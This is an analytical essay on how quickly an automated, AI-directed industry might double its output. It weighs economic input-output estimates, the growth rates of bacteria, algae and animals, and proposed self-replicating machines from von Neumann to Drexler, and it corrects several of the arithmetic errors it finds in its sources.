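Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar figure by two simpler methods in their research note for Forethought. One method divides US manufacturing's $5.4 trillion of capital by its value added of $2.6 trillion a year, which gives about 2.1 years. The note prints this formula inverted, as yearly value added divided by capital, although its examples use it correctly. It also gives the manufacturing figures in billions of dollars instead of trillions.

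They then adjust this figure for the cost of robots and the gain from running factories at night, and they expect the gain to outweigh the cost. They guess that putting very capable AI in charge of everything would make production two to four times faster. That gives a doubling time of about a year or less.

Their other method starts from a single robot. They assume it costs $100,000 to make and does $240,000 worth of work a year, six times a labourer's pay, because it works day and night and is twice as productive as the average worker. The note inverts this ratio too, but the correct calculation, cost divided by yearly work, gives a payback time of five months.

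The price of a robot today includes only a small charge for the factory that makes it. If a factory's cost is normally spread over ten years and the number of robots has to double in one, that charge rises about tenfold. Davidson and Hadshar think that this, together with the expense of building in a hurry, lengthens the doubling time to between one and two years. Not having to pay human engineers and managers brings it back to about one year. They put less weight on this method, and their note gives two different results for it, a doubling time on the order of a year in the main text and "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

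The agreement with Binder is weaker confirmation than it seems. Davidson and Hadshar credit the manufacturing comparison to Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt, whose earlier work also contributed to Binder's series. The comparison is a simplified version of Binder's calculation that leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that factories depend on. The robot estimate is more independent, but its adjustments are guesses. The case for a one-year doubling time therefore depends mostly on Binder's tables.

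### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy is far from the mix that grows fastest. Machinery makes up 1.1% of US output, compared with 17% in Binder's fastest mix. Metal production rises from 0.6% to nearly 7%, and construction from about 5% to about 20%. Much of current US output, such as restaurant meals and medical care, can't be used to build factories.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* begins with a simple model of the switch. Suppose that investors put a share i of today's output into a separate automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at a rate g. If each dollar of yearly output requires k dollars of capital, the new sector becomes as large as today's whole economy after

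t = (1/g) ln(1 + gk/i)

years. Americans now put about 13% of output into structures, equipment and housing. If all of that went to the automated sector, Binder estimates that total output would double in about five years. If only 0.1% of output did, it would take about twelve. Cutting the investment 130-fold adds only seven years because the new sector soon supplies nearly all of its own capital.

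Binder then models 71 industries and looks for the fastest path that never lets living standards fall. The best path is much the same whatever the planner eventually wants. A planner who wants as many shoes as possible in twenty years should still build machine tools, steelworks and power stations first, and switch to shoes near the end.

Machinery and metals double within months, because they start small and the economy can redirect much of its output to them. Utilities, mainly electricity, are the slowest of the important industries because they are already large and power stations need a lot of capital relative to their output.

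| Conditions | First doubling of utilities | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Present operating hours, no construction delays | 4.3 years | 1.9 years |
| Emergency utilisation, no construction delays | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| Emergency utilisation, half-year delay, half of output invested | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |

With a one-year delay and 30% of output invested, the first doubling takes almost seven years. Investing more than about 70% hardly helps, because the industries that make machines cannot expand any faster. Breaking up existing buildings and equipment for parts saves a few months at most, because most of that capital is in use and much of it is housing.

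The number of robots would pass 20 million, about four times the number of industrial robots today, around the fourth year and reach hundreds of millions by the eighth. These timings are counted from full automation and assume that the mix of industries at that point is the same as today's. Binder expects that companies would already have moved towards robots and machinery by then, which would shorten the switch. But investors might hesitate and the first automated construction crews would make mistakes, which would slow it. He does not estimate which effect is larger.

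### AI-directed human labour

A buildout could start before robots are skilful enough to do the work. Forethought expects an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers, which requires only cognitive abilities. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch their work and give them instructions. AI could also plan production across whole companies and coordinate thousands of people on one project.

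Davidson and Hadshar estimate that human labour directed by AI could increase physical output about tenfold. They expect workers to become twice as productive, because the best workers in a company produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. They allow another factor of three for better-run companies and a factor of two for office workers who move into manual jobs. The product is 12, which they round down to ten.

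That is probably too high. Good companies are productive partly because they have good workers, so multiplying the two factors counts some of the gain twice. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a much lower estimate of the gain from better management. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from its inputs than the average plant. Only about a third of the variation between plants comes from things that AI could replace, such as management, research and worker education.

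People also need machines to work with. In Binder's model, running every plant around the clock slightly more than doubles the growth rate, so existing equipment is unlikely to produce ten times as much. Producing ten times as much would also require about ten times the steel and electricity, unless factories wasted far less.

Even a twofold gain would help at the start, when machinery and construction workers would be scarce. People could build the first robots and automated factories, and AI could train these workers for unfamiliar jobs far faster than companies can today. This stage could begin quickly wherever workers accepted it. Davidson and Hadshar note that its speed would depend on regulation and on how well people adapted.

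### Would chips hold it back?

One slow industry could hold back all the others. Robots and data centres, for example, need chips, and new chip factories can be slow to start, as TSMC's was in Arizona. The most advanced chips depend on lithography machines that only ASML makes. Even in a finished factory, an advanced wafer takes about 90 days to produce.

Binder (djbinder) answered this objection on LessWrong. He distinguishes between growth from today's starting point and growth after the economy has reached its fastest mix. In the fastest mix, he does not see how chips could be the limit, because chipmaking needs only a small part of the capital and the economy can make up for long lead times by building more chipmaking capacity. If a chip factory takes two years longer to start up than other plants in an economy growing at 0.59 a year, its builders have to plan for an economy three times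 as large as the one in which they begin. This is feasible when data centres account for 0.5% of output and all electronics for about 6%.

This answer is less convincing for the first few years. More spending cannot immediately produce many more lithography machines, because ASML's suppliers would have to expand too. Binder doubts that chips would limit early growth either, but he says that he has not studied this in detail and that the problem may not show up in his model because it groups chips into a larger category. He also assumes that AI needs about as much computing power as the human brain. If it needed a thousand times as much, he thinks growth could slow considerably until the cost came down.

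Older chips are easier to make in quantity, though they use more power for the same work. A superintelligence might also get more work from each chip with better software. A chip shortage could plausibly delay the first doublings by a few years, but it would change the later growth rate only if it lasted through several rounds of factory building.

### Tasks that resist automation

Jobs that only people can do are a more serious threat to the estimate. The economists Jones and Tonetti calculate that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at their actual rate, the US would have lost 87% of its growth in output per unit of labour and capital by 2023. Across the industries they studied, machines improved at least three percentage points a year faster than workers. But better machines did little to raise output when production also depended on slow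 human tasks, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links.

Binder's growth rates assume that robots can do every task in the industries that make capital goods. He answers that people freed from other work could fill any gaps, but this treats workers as interchangeable. If robots could not repair lithography machines, millions of former drivers and accountants could not start doing so the next day. AI direction would make retraining much easier, and a superintelligence would have strong reason to redesign a process to avoid a job that robots could not do. Gaps would matter most for tasks that need rare physical skills, at a time when few robots exist.

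### Demand, and whether anyone would do it

Some people doubt that an economy could keep doubling, because consumers would not want that much more. Binder replies that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, before counting anything new that people might want. Ordinary consumption could therefore support a little over three doublings. Growth beyond that would need another purpose, such as an arms race or a superintelligence's own buildout.

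Vasco Grilo makes a broader criticism. He shared a podcast interview with Binder (Moorhouse 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*) on the Effective Altruism Forum, and thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. This is right about the input-output calculation, which gives the fastest growth that a set of production methods allows, assuming that machines can do all the work and that somebody wants to grow that fast. It provides no evidence for or against either assumption.

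Binder also argues that someone would want to build an industry that copies itself without human labour. Regulation could slow growth in one place, but an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, and a country that allowed it would soon be much richer and better armed than its rivals. If the United States refused and China did not, China would have a vastly larger industrial base within a few years. Both could agree to stop, but they would also have to prevent every other country from getting the robots and the AI.

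This makes it likely that somebody would try if the technology existed. It is weaker evidence that growth would come near the maximum rate, since governments could allow robots but still tax them, inspect them and limit where companies can build. Human reluctance would matter much less if a superintelligence already controlled enough industry to expand by itself. In that case, the Von Neumann growth rate is a reasonable estimate of the fastest it could initially grow with present methods, and the largest remaining doubt is whether the robots could do all the work.

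## How fast do living things multiply, and what sets their speed?

If robots did all the work using present production methods, industry would double in about a year. Many organisms double much faster. Some bacteria take about ten minutes and fruit flies a day or two, although elephants take about ten years. How much the fast organisms support a forecast of very fast buildout depends on what food they had, what biologists counted, and why other species are so much slower.

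### Doubling times under good conditions

A doubling time can refer to cells, to biomass (the mass of living matter) or to a population of whole organisms. In a very young fruit fly embryo, the nuclei divide about every nine minutes, faster than almost any bacterium does. But the embryo gains no mass, because it is only dividing up material that was already in the egg, much as the robot that reproduces by inserting a fuse only completes a copy that was already nearly built.

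In the table below, the figures for microbes and duckweed describe growth in biomass, and the figures for animals describe growth in population.

| Organism | Doubling time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens*, a marine bacterium | 9.4 minutes | Rich broth |
| *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium | 20 minutes | Standard laboratory culture |
| *Synechococcus* UTEX 2973, a cyanobacterium | 1.9 hours | Strong light, added carbon dioxide |
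| *Picochlorum celeri*, a microalga | about 2 hours | Strong light, added carbon dioxide |
| Duckweeds | 1.3 to 4.5 days | Nutrient solution, artificial light |
| Fruit fly | 1.2 days (calculated) | Unlimited food, no early deaths |
| Rat | 6 to 7 weeks | Unlimited food and space |
| African elephant | about 10 years | Good habitat, little hunting |
| Human | about 17 years | Large families, few early deaths |

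The bacterial figures come from *High-cell-density fed-batch cultivations of Vibrio natriegens* and *Fast-Growing Engineered Microbes*. Yu and colleagues reported the cyanobacterium in 2015, and Weissman and colleagues reported the microalga in 2018. Ziegler and colleagues measured the duckweeds, tiny floating plants, in 2015. The Salk Institute (2021) describes one of them, *Wolffia*, as the fastest-growing plant known. The elephant figure uses Calef's 1988 estimate that herds can grow by at most 7% a year. The human figure assumes growth of 4% a year, a rate that the interviewer Rob Wiblin mentions in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*.

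Forethought calculated its fruit fly figure from the insect's life cycle. At 29°C an egg becomes an adult in seven days, and a female can then lay up to 100 eggs a day. If every egg survives, two flies become 202 in eight days, doubling every 1.2 days. Many eggs and larvae die in practice, but even if three-quarters of them died and development took ten days, the population would still double every two days. A three-day delay before breeding slows growth about as much as losing three-quarters of the eggs, just as construction delays slow a fast-growing industry. The rat figure comes from an Indian school textbook, which gives the brown rat a growth rate of 0.015 a day, or a doubling every 46 days.

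None of these speeds lasts long. Biologists have seen *V. natriegens* double in under ten minutes only for short periods, according to *Unraveling the impact of pH, sodium concentration, and medium osmolality*. *Analytic derivation of bacterial growth laws from a simple model* describes how bacteria placed in a fresh medium hardly grow at first, then speed up, and only then grow exponentially. Exponential growth ends when food runs short or waste builds up. At one doubling every 20 minutes, a single *E. coli* cell would become ten grams of bacteria in about 14 hours, which is roughly as much as a litre of broth can feed.

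### Ribosomes making ribosomes

A ribosome is a molecular machine that makes proteins by joining amino acids in the order a gene specifies. It is partly protein itself, so ribosomes have to make the protein parts of new ribosomes. *Costs of ribosomal RNA stabilization affect ribosome composition at maximum growth rate* gives the simplest calculation of how long this takes. An *E. coli* ribosome has about 55 proteins containing some 7,400 amino acids, and it can join 21 amino acids a second. One ribosome can therefore make the proteins for another in 7,400/21 seconds, or about six minutes.

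Those six minutes are the time a ribosome takes to make a ribosome's worth of protein, though the paper treats them as the shortest possible doubling time. A cell has thousands of ribosomes making different proteins at once. If they made only ribosomal proteins, the cell would double in 0.693 × 6 minutes, or about four minutes.

Real cells also need many other proteins. Let φ be the share of a cell's protein that is in ribosomes, k the number of amino acids a ribosome joins per second, and L the number in one ribosome. The growth rate is then

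r = φk/L,

and the doubling time is about four minutes divided by φ. If a fifth of the protein is in ribosomes, the cell doubles in about 20 minutes, as *E. coli* does. If a twentieth is, it takes about 80 minutes.

Experiments largely confirm this relationship. Better food increases both the growth rate and the share of the cell's protein that is in ribosomes, and a graph of one against the other is close to a straight line, which is one of the bacterial growth laws. *Emergence of robust growth laws from optimal regulation of ribosome synthesis* reports that cells growing at the same rate have about the same make-up, largely regardless of which nutrients they grow on. *Bridging energy and proteome allocation models allows prediction of the resource cost* points out that slow-growing cells have more ribosomes than the line predicts.

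Scott and colleagues explained the pattern in 2010 with a theory that *Systems and Photosystems* summarises. They divided a bacterium's protein into a fixed part, a part for ribosomes and a part for taking in and processing food. The last two share what the fixed part leaves, so a larger share for one means a smaller share for the other. When food needs little processing, more of the protein can go into ribosomes and the cell grows faster.

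Yeast, whose cells are larger and more complex, follows a similar law. *Principles of cellular resource allocation revealed by condition-dependent proteome profiling* reports that ribosomes made up about 8% of the protein in the slowest-growing yeast cells and 30% in fast-growing ones. This share rises linearly with growth rate, and the slope implies that each extra doubling per hour would take another 35% of the cell's protein, so yeast could not grow much faster without better ribosomes.

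Belliveau and Chure examined whether something other than ribosomes might limit how fast *E. coli* grows. They estimated the speeds of the cell's main processes and compared them with measurements of nearly all its proteins. A cell can take in sugar faster by adding more transporters, and it can start a second round of DNA copying before the first has finished. Adding ribosomes does not remove the limit in the same way, because each extra ribosome needs its own set of proteins. They conclude that this firmly limits the growth rate.

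Ribosomes also contain RNA, which adds another loop. Enzymes called RNA polymerases make the RNA, and ribosomes make the RNA polymerases. According to Physics Magazine, this loop sets a second speed limit alongside the one from ribosomal proteins. The cell grows fastest when neither loop slows the other, as in an economy of machine works and steelworks.

### Ready-made food

The fastest bacteria rely heavily on nutrients they don't have to make themselves. *Chasing bacterial chassis for metabolic engineering* gives a doubling time for *V. natriegens* of 15 minutes in brain heart infusion, a broth made from animal brains and hearts, with added salts, and 9.8 minutes with sea salt instead. The broth supplies amino acids, vitamins and the building blocks of DNA, so the bacteria need fewer enzymes to make them and have room for more ribosomes. On glucose and minerals alone, *V. natriegens* takes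 about 25 minutes to double, and *E. coli* takes about an hour instead of 20 minutes.

Cyanobacteria and algae have to make their own sugar as well, from light, water and carbon dioxide. Much of their protein goes into capturing light and fixing carbon. Rubisco, the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide, handles only a few molecules a second, so cells need a lot of it. The fastest cyanobacteria and algae double in about two hours, roughly five times as long as *V. natriegens* takes on glucose and 12 times as long as it takes in rich broth.

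Crowding slows them much more. In a reasonably sunny place, sunlight averages about 200 watts per square metre over day and night. If plants or algae store 3% of that energy as biomass, at 20 kilojoules per gram, each square metre produces about 26 grams of dry biomass a day. A thin layer of 26 grams could double in about a day, but a layer of a kilogram would need more than a month. Once the surface is full, exponential growth requires spreading onto new ground.

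A buildout that started from ore, air and sunlight would be more like an alga than a bacterium in broth. The ten-minute figure is therefore a poor comparison unless something else supplies refined materials at the same pace.

### Body size

Large organisms usually multiply more slowly than small ones. Across many species, an animal 10,000 times heavier than another uses only about 1,000 times as much energy, so each gram of its body gets a tenth as much. Building a gram of new tissue takes a similar amount of energy in both, so growth takes about ten times as long. More generally, the doubling time rises with the fourth root of body mass.

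A rat weighs about 300,000 times as much as a fruit fly. If doubling time rises with the fourth root of body weight, a rat population should take about 23 times as long to double as a fly population, or about 47 days if flies take two. The textbook figure is 46 days, though the close match is partly luck. The same rule predicts that elephants, which are some 13,000 times heavier than rats, should double in 16 months, but they take ten years.

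Biologists disagree about why energy use rises more slowly than mass. One explanation is that blood vessels and other supply networks take up more space and deliver less to each cell as bodies get larger. The Santa Fe Institute's podcast Complexity describes research that traces biological speed limits to the energy needed to make and repair parts.

These patterns concern the size of a single organism, not total mass. A tonne of bacteria can double as fast as a gram if every cell has enough food and can get rid of its waste. So industry's huge mass is not in itself a reason for it to grow slowly. The minimum size of a complete self-replicating system matters more. A bacterium fits everything it needs to copy itself into about a trillionth of a gram, while industry currently needs mines, power stations, steelworks and chip factories in many countries.

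### How people use the comparison

Davidson and Hadshar use organisms to estimate the fastest rate at which robots could eventually multiply. They want machines that could make all the other machines in a modern economy, and they think bacteria may be too simple to do that, so they look for fast-growing animals with brains. They first choose the fruit fly, but because it is weak and has limited intelligence, they add the rat as a more cautious comparison.

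Davidson and Hadshar suggest two ways replicators like these could be useful. The replicators might have instincts that make them stop copying themselves and start building more complex machines, or they might take instructions from an AI. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that a fruit fly can't take such instructions, because nobody can load a program into its brain.

Having a brain is a questionable test, because a rat does not use its brain to build its young. Genes and chemical signals control an embryo's growth, as they do a plant's. The rat shows that a body with muscles, senses and a capable brain can grow from food within weeks, but not that something with a brain can make whatever its owner wants at the same speed.

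Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who has influenced many AI forecasts, makes a similar argument in his 80,000 Hours interview. He cites cyanobacteria that double in 12 hours, duckweed that doubles in a couple of days, and fruit flies that can multiply a hundredfold within weeks. The fastest cyanobacteria double several times faster than he says. Fruit flies that multiply a hundredfold in two or three weeks double every two to three days, which is slower than Forethought's figure but probably closer to what real flies achieve. Shulman concludes that physical systems with bodies, manipulators and computing can double very quickly. His forecast for machines is more cautious. He estimates from their costs that chips, robots and solar panels could pay for themselves in well under a year, and he thinks energy production could eventually double in about a month.

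Wiblin objects that larger and more complicated organisms take longer to double, which suggests that an economy full of complicated products might need years to double. Shulman accepts the trend but says much of it comes from the difficulty of finding food. He points to chickens, which grow enormous in six weeks when they have all the food they can eat. He adds that people need years of learning, while a trained AI can be copied immediately.

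The chicken data support him only partly. Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised a breed from 1957 and a breed from 2005 on the same diet. At eight weeks the older birds weighed 0.9 kg and the modern ones 4.2 kg, so food alone doesn't explain the difference. Breeding more than quadrupled the birds' weight at that age, but the average time they took to double in weight over those weeks fell only from about 12 days to eight. A flock also grows more slowly than an individual bird, because each chick has to hatch from an egg and hens take months to start laying.

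Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI, has suggested that a very capable AI might design insects that doubled in number every two days and then merged, by something like metamorphosis, into large biological robots. The robots would build ordinary factories and mines. This could happen before anyone had machine replicators, because living cells already copy themselves. In his example, a gram of insects becomes ten billion 100 kg robots after about 100 days of growth and some weeks of transformation.

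The arithmetic is right, but the insects would need too much food. Insects need about two kilograms of dry feed for each kilogram they gain, so producing a billion tonnes of them would take about two billion tonnes of feed, equal to two-thirds of the world's yearly grain harvest. They would eat half of that feed in the last two days. Also, no known animal forms by merging thousands of smaller ones. Engineered organisms might be useful on a smaller scale, especially for making materials, but they could not multiply this fast without a much larger food supply.

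### What organisms depend on

No organism makes steel, advanced chips or grid electricity. A growing bacterium is about 70% water, and the rest is mostly carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and hydrogen, which it assembles at moderate temperatures. A steelworks has to heat ore to well over 1,000°C, and a chip factory needs extremely pure materials, so the doubling time of rats is not evidence that a steelworks or chip factory could copy itself in six weeks.

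Living things can make some hard materials. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* gives bone as an example of a material that cells build indirectly, by first making proteins that put minerals in place. Diatoms, a group of algae, build silica shells and can still double in a day, so making hard minerals does not rule out fast growth. But biology has no comparable way to make structural metals or electronics.

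Animals also rely on other organisms for food. The doubling times of rats and flies leave out the plants that feed them, much as growth figures for wartime shipyards leave out the steelworks that supplied them.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose duckweed grows at 0.5 a day when nothing eats it, and an insect turns a fifth of the duckweed it eats into its own body. If the insects weigh f times as much as the duckweed and both grow at the same rate g, then

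g = 0.5/(1 + 5f).

The insects and plants together double in about two days if the insects weigh a tenth as much as the plants, and in a little over eight days if they weigh the same. Including the food supply therefore slows growth severalfold, but the doubling time is still days rather than years. The calculation assumes that light, water, minerals and space remain plentiful.

Real ecosystems can be much slower. The world's plants contain about 450 billion tonnes of carbon, nearly all of it on land (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo 2018). Field and colleagues (1998) estimated that land plants add about 56 billion tonnes a year, which gives a payback time of eight years. Algae and other photosynthetic organisms in the ocean contain only about a billion tonnes but add nearly 50 billion a year, for a payback time of about a week. Forests are slow largely because they keep so much carbon in wood that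 lasts for decades. Both ecosystems are crowded, and most growth replaces what dies or gets eaten, so neither is growing near its maximum speed. But the difference fits Binder's argument that an economy trying to grow quickly should avoid expensive, long-lived capital.

Cyanobacteria and duckweed are therefore better evidence for a fast buildout than rats or flies, even though they have no brains. They build almost everything they need from light, air, water and dissolved minerals. Their degree of closure is much nearer to what an independent industry would need, and they still double in hours or days.

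### Does biology set a speed ceiling?

Davidson and Hadshar treat their guess of days or weeks as a limit on how fast robots could ever double. But an animal that doubles in two days shows only that this speed is possible, so it doesn't set an upper limit. Algae and bacteria double faster, and Forethought's own extrapolation from falling production costs also gives doubling times of less than a day.

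*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* takes the opposite view, that organisms set only a lower bound on what is possible. This is logically correct, but how much faster a designed system could be depends partly on how close evolution has come to the best available design.

Evolution did not select for fast growth alone. *From coarse to fine* reports that *E. coli* cells short of sugar made more of many proteins that did not help them use the sugar they had. Half of the additional proteins were for swimming or a general part of metabolism. Such proteins may help a cell find other food, but they take up space that could go to ribosomes. According to the Salk Institute, plants face similar trade-offs between growing and putting down roots or resisting pests. Shulman notes that solar panels already capture a much larger share of sunlight than plants do, and that plants cannot organise large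 projects such as pumping nutrients up from the deep ocean.

In fast-growing bacteria, though, evolution seems to have left much less room for faster growth. Belliveau and Chure found little inefficiency in *E. coli*'s main processes. Researchers have also argued that ribosomes contain many short proteins of similar length because this lets cells make them in parallel. *Fast-Growing Engineered Microbes* reports that a search through a library of *V. natriegens* mutants found none that grew faster. *V. natriegens* doubles in 9.4 minutes, about two to three times the four minutes calculated for *E. coli*'s ribosomes if they made only more ribosomes.

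The physicist Jeremy England found that *E. coli* gives off at most about six times as much heat as the second law of thermodynamics requires, according to Trafton (2013), in *Beware of the speed of E. coli replication*. At least for bacteria copying themselves, this weakens the claim in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* that organisms are nowhere near the limits of energy efficiency. But England calculated the heat from a cell made of particular materials and growing at a particular speed, which does not show how fast a different kind of machine could grow.

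Cells that rely on ribosomes like these probably can't double in much less than four minutes. This biological limit does not cap the speed of a buildout, because a machine that made its parts another way would have different limits.

Biology is strong evidence that complex systems need not take years to copy themselves, since organisms can do it in hours or days, some with little more than light, air, water and minerals. But nobody has shown that a buildout dependent on steel, chips and power stations can grow that fast. The biological evidence would be much more relevant if a superintelligence could replace most of those things with materials that cells already make. The growth rate of algae would then be a reasonable starting point for the parts made that way, and the remaining metal and electronics would probably determine how fast the whole system could grow.

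## What have designs for self-replicating machines promised, and what has been built?

Engineers and scientists have tried since the 1940s to design machines that copy themselves as organisms do. The published replication times for these designs range from 54 years to 17 minutes, and nobody has built any of the machines. The designers arrived at these times in very different ways, and some assumed the hardest parts would come ready-made.

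### Von Neumann's replicator

John von Neumann, who also worked out the growth rate that Binder uses for industry, was the first to show what a self-reproducing machine must contain. In lectures in 1949, he answered the old objection that such a machine would need an endless series of descriptions. To copy itself, the machine needs a description of itself, but that description is part of the machine, so it seems to need a description too, and so on.

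Von Neumann's design, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calls deceptively simple, has four parts. A constructor builds whatever machine a description specifies. A copier duplicates descriptions. A controller runs the constructor and copier in the right order. The fourth part is a description of the constructor, copier and controller, stored on something like a tape.

The controller first has the copier duplicate the tape. The constructor then follows the instructions on one copy and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. Finally, the controller attaches the other copy of the tape to the new machine and releases it. The tape doesn't need to contain a description of itself, because the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, following its instructions and copying it.

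If the tape also describes some other device, every new machine comes with one, so a replicating factory could make useful products as well as copies of itself. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, von Neumann also wanted machines that could mutate and become more capable over the generations. A buildout would only need factories that can make their own parts, not machines that evolve or a constructor that can build any machine.

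Von Neumann showed that self-replication is logically possible, but he left out almost everything that determines its speed. His machine floats among an unlimited supply of finished girders, switches and artificial muscles, and he put off the question of energy. He himself warned that starting with parts that are too complex defines the problem away. He guessed that a machine would need millions of simple parts before it could build something as complex as itself.

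*Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) argues that copying errors accumulate in any replicator whose parts have limited accuracy, and that designers must accept slower replication to get fewer errors. This matters most for space probes far from anyone who could correct the errors. Factories on Earth could check each new machine against the original design.

### Factories, desert robots and probes

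NASA's 1980 summer study has the most detailed design for a whole factory. It includes Freitas and Zachary's 100-ton lunar plant, or "seed", which would copy itself in a year from lunar soil and sunlight. Freitas and Gilbreath explain that the team chose the one-year replication time as a reasonable working figure and then estimated what machinery it would require. The 100-ton mass was a compromise, based partly on what four Apollo missions could have carried. Mass estimates for the machines that make parts ranged from 137 kg to 20 tons.

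The study calculated that a factory needing all 84 chemical elements used by US industry, in the same proportions, would have to process about 3,000 tons of soil for each ton of product. A factory designed around 18 elements would need 45 tons. In both cases, 2 to 14 tons of soil would supply over 90% of the material, and most of the digging would be for the rest.

The team proposed to develop the factory in four phases:

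- **A:** a robot assembles a copy of itself from supplied parts, and the copy does the same.
- **B:** the robot also assembles other useful products.
- **C:** the robot gets only metal bars, sheets and similar stock, and has to make the parts and the machines that make them.
- **D:** the system starts from raw soil.

*Self-replicating systems*, another NASA engineering study from 1980, laid out a 20-year development programme. NASA never carried it out.

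In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a colony of small robots, called auxons, that would cover a desert with solar panels. Some would scrape up dirt, others would carry it to electric furnaces, and others would shape the metal and silicon into panels and more robots. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives the colony's doubling time as three to six months. Lackner and Wendt kept to the ten most common elements in desert soil, so that the colony would not have to process far more dirt than it used. Their furnaces, running at up to 2,300°C, would use silicon and carbon to strip oxygen from the metals, then recover the silicon and carbon for reuse.

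Companies had tried much of this chemistry before. According to Bass's *Robot, Build Thyself*, Reynolds Metals had built a pilot plant that made aluminium with carbon, which worked but cost too much. The rest of the design is much less detailed. Lackner and Wendt drew no blueprints for the robots and did not say what they would consist of or how the colony would make chips. They admitted that hydrogen would probably leak from the furnaces. A colony the size of a football field, doubling every six months, would take 16 years to cover North America, not the ten that Bass gives. Twenty doublings in ten years would cover only about 5,600 square kilometres.

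*Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) estimates that a small spacecraft could reproduce about 70% of its mass with technology that exists or soon will. The proposed probe would weigh under 100 kg, collect metal from asteroids and print mechanical parts from a paste of metal powder and binder. It would bring its chips, solar cells, lasers and wiring from Earth, because the machines that print electronics are too large and complex for it to copy. The paper gives no replication time.

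Nearly all of the 70% is the mining and printing equipment, so each copy saves little mass launched from Earth. An ordinary probe without that equipment would weigh 25 kg, while each copy of the self-replicating probe needs about 23 kg of parts from Earth. Launching the self-replicating probe would save money only after about 17 copies. Raising the 70% to 75% would cut that to seven copies.

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's 2013 paper *Eternity in Six Hours* made the largest claim. As Epoch AI describes it, they combined an interstellar probe design from the 1980s with a procedure for taking planets apart, and argued that humanity could launch a project within decades to colonise the whole reachable universe. To get enough energy for the launches, machines would turn Mercury into solar collectors, and the first collectors would power the making of more. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed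 that turning rock into a working collector in orbit would take five years, and calculated that Mercury would be gone in about 31 years. For the probes, they considered replicators ranging from 30 grams, based on what biology and nanotechnology might allow, to 500 tons, close to a design that Freitas published in 1980, but they did not design one.

| Design | Seed mass | Replication time | Closure | Left unsolved |
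|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas's probe (1980) | 443 tons | 54 years | Complete | Detailed design of the factory |
| NASA lunar factory (1980) | 100 tons | 1 year, assumed | Complete in principle, though importing 5–10% might be cheaper | Full parts list, smallest workable size |
| Auxons (1995) | About 20 kg per robot | 3–6 months for the colony | Complete | Robot designs, chipmaking, furnace leaks |
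| Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) | 30 grams to 500 tons | 5 years per collector | Complete | The replicators themselves |
| Borgue and Hein (2020) | Under 100 kg | None given | About 70% | Chips, solar cells, lasers |

### The last few per cent

Small gaps in closure can matter more than the speed of the machines. Suppose a 100-ton factory could copy itself every year, but each copy needs 5 tons of imported chips and bearings, and suppliers can deliver only 50 tons a year. One factory becomes 16 after four years. Copying all 16 in the fifth year would take 80 tons of imports, so only ten copies can be built. From then on the number rises by ten a year and reaches 76 at the end of the tenth year, compared with 1,024 under complete closure.

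If N is the number of factories, r their growth rate with unlimited imports, S the yearly supply of imports and v the amount each copy needs, then

dN/dt = the smaller of rN and S/v.

If the suppliers expand by 10% a year, the factories eventually grow at the same rate, doubling about every seven years. Better closure would only postpone the shortage. Raising closure from 95% to 99% would reduce imports to one ton per copy and delay the shortage by only about two years.

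Once a buildout on Earth outgrew the rest of the world's industry, it would have to copy its suppliers as well. Measuring closure by mass understates how hard that would be, because a factory's chips may weigh very little, but making them requires some of the most complicated plants in the world.

Each machine added to close a gap has its own parts, some of which may need further machines to make them. Freitas and Gilbreath point out that the process ends only if making each part requires, on average, less than one new kind of part. A design with 1,000 kinds of parts grows to 2,000 if the average is 0.5, to 10,000 if it is 0.9, and to 100,000 if it is 0.99. Nobody knows the true figure, which is one reason the smallest self-sufficient machine economy could be either a compact factory or much of modern industry. In *Are self replicating machines feasible*, Alex Ellery, an engineer who works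 on lunar manufacturing, calls nearly complete closure of matter, energy and information the most critical issue for self-replication.

### Drexler's case for molecular machines

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed atomically precise manufacturing, which would not need smelters or machine shops. Tiny machines would hold reactive molecules and press them against a workpiece so that they bond in exactly the right place. His main evidence was the ribosome, which already builds complex molecules from stored instructions. He thought engineers could begin with proteins and use them to build stiffer machines, eventually made from materials like diamond.

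In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler estimated that a replicator made of roughly a billion atoms would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. He assumed it would add roughly a million atoms a second, which is close to the speed of the fastest enzymes. At that rate, one replicator would become 68 billion in ten hours. His more technical *Nanosystems* (1992) describes a desktop factory with machines fixed in place inside it. The factory would weigh about a kilogram and make about a kilogram of products an hour.

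Small machines have an advantage in speed. The tip of a short robot arm can move about as fast as the tip of a long one, but it has less far to go. An arm a tenth as long can therefore make ten times as many movements a second. If the parts it handles are also a tenth as long, it processes its own mass in a tenth of the time. It weighs a thousandth as much, so replication time should rise with the cube root of mass.

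In organisms, replication time rises more slowly, with roughly the fourth root of mass. Shrinking NASA's 100-ton factory to the mass of a bacterium would cut its replication time from a year to about seven seconds by the cube-root rule, or about five minutes by the fourth-root rule. Neither figure is a sensible forecast, because the one-year replication time was an assumption and nobody knows how to build a smelter the size of a bacterium.

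*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that Freitas's probe, the lunar factory and the auxons lie close to the trend for organisms. It suggests that replicators a metre or more across would take months or years to copy themselves unless they used nanoscale manufacturing. This is weak evidence. By the survey's own formula, an organism with the mass of the lunar factory would take about ten years to replicate. The survey also uses the mass of one robot for the auxons, although only a whole colony could copy itself.

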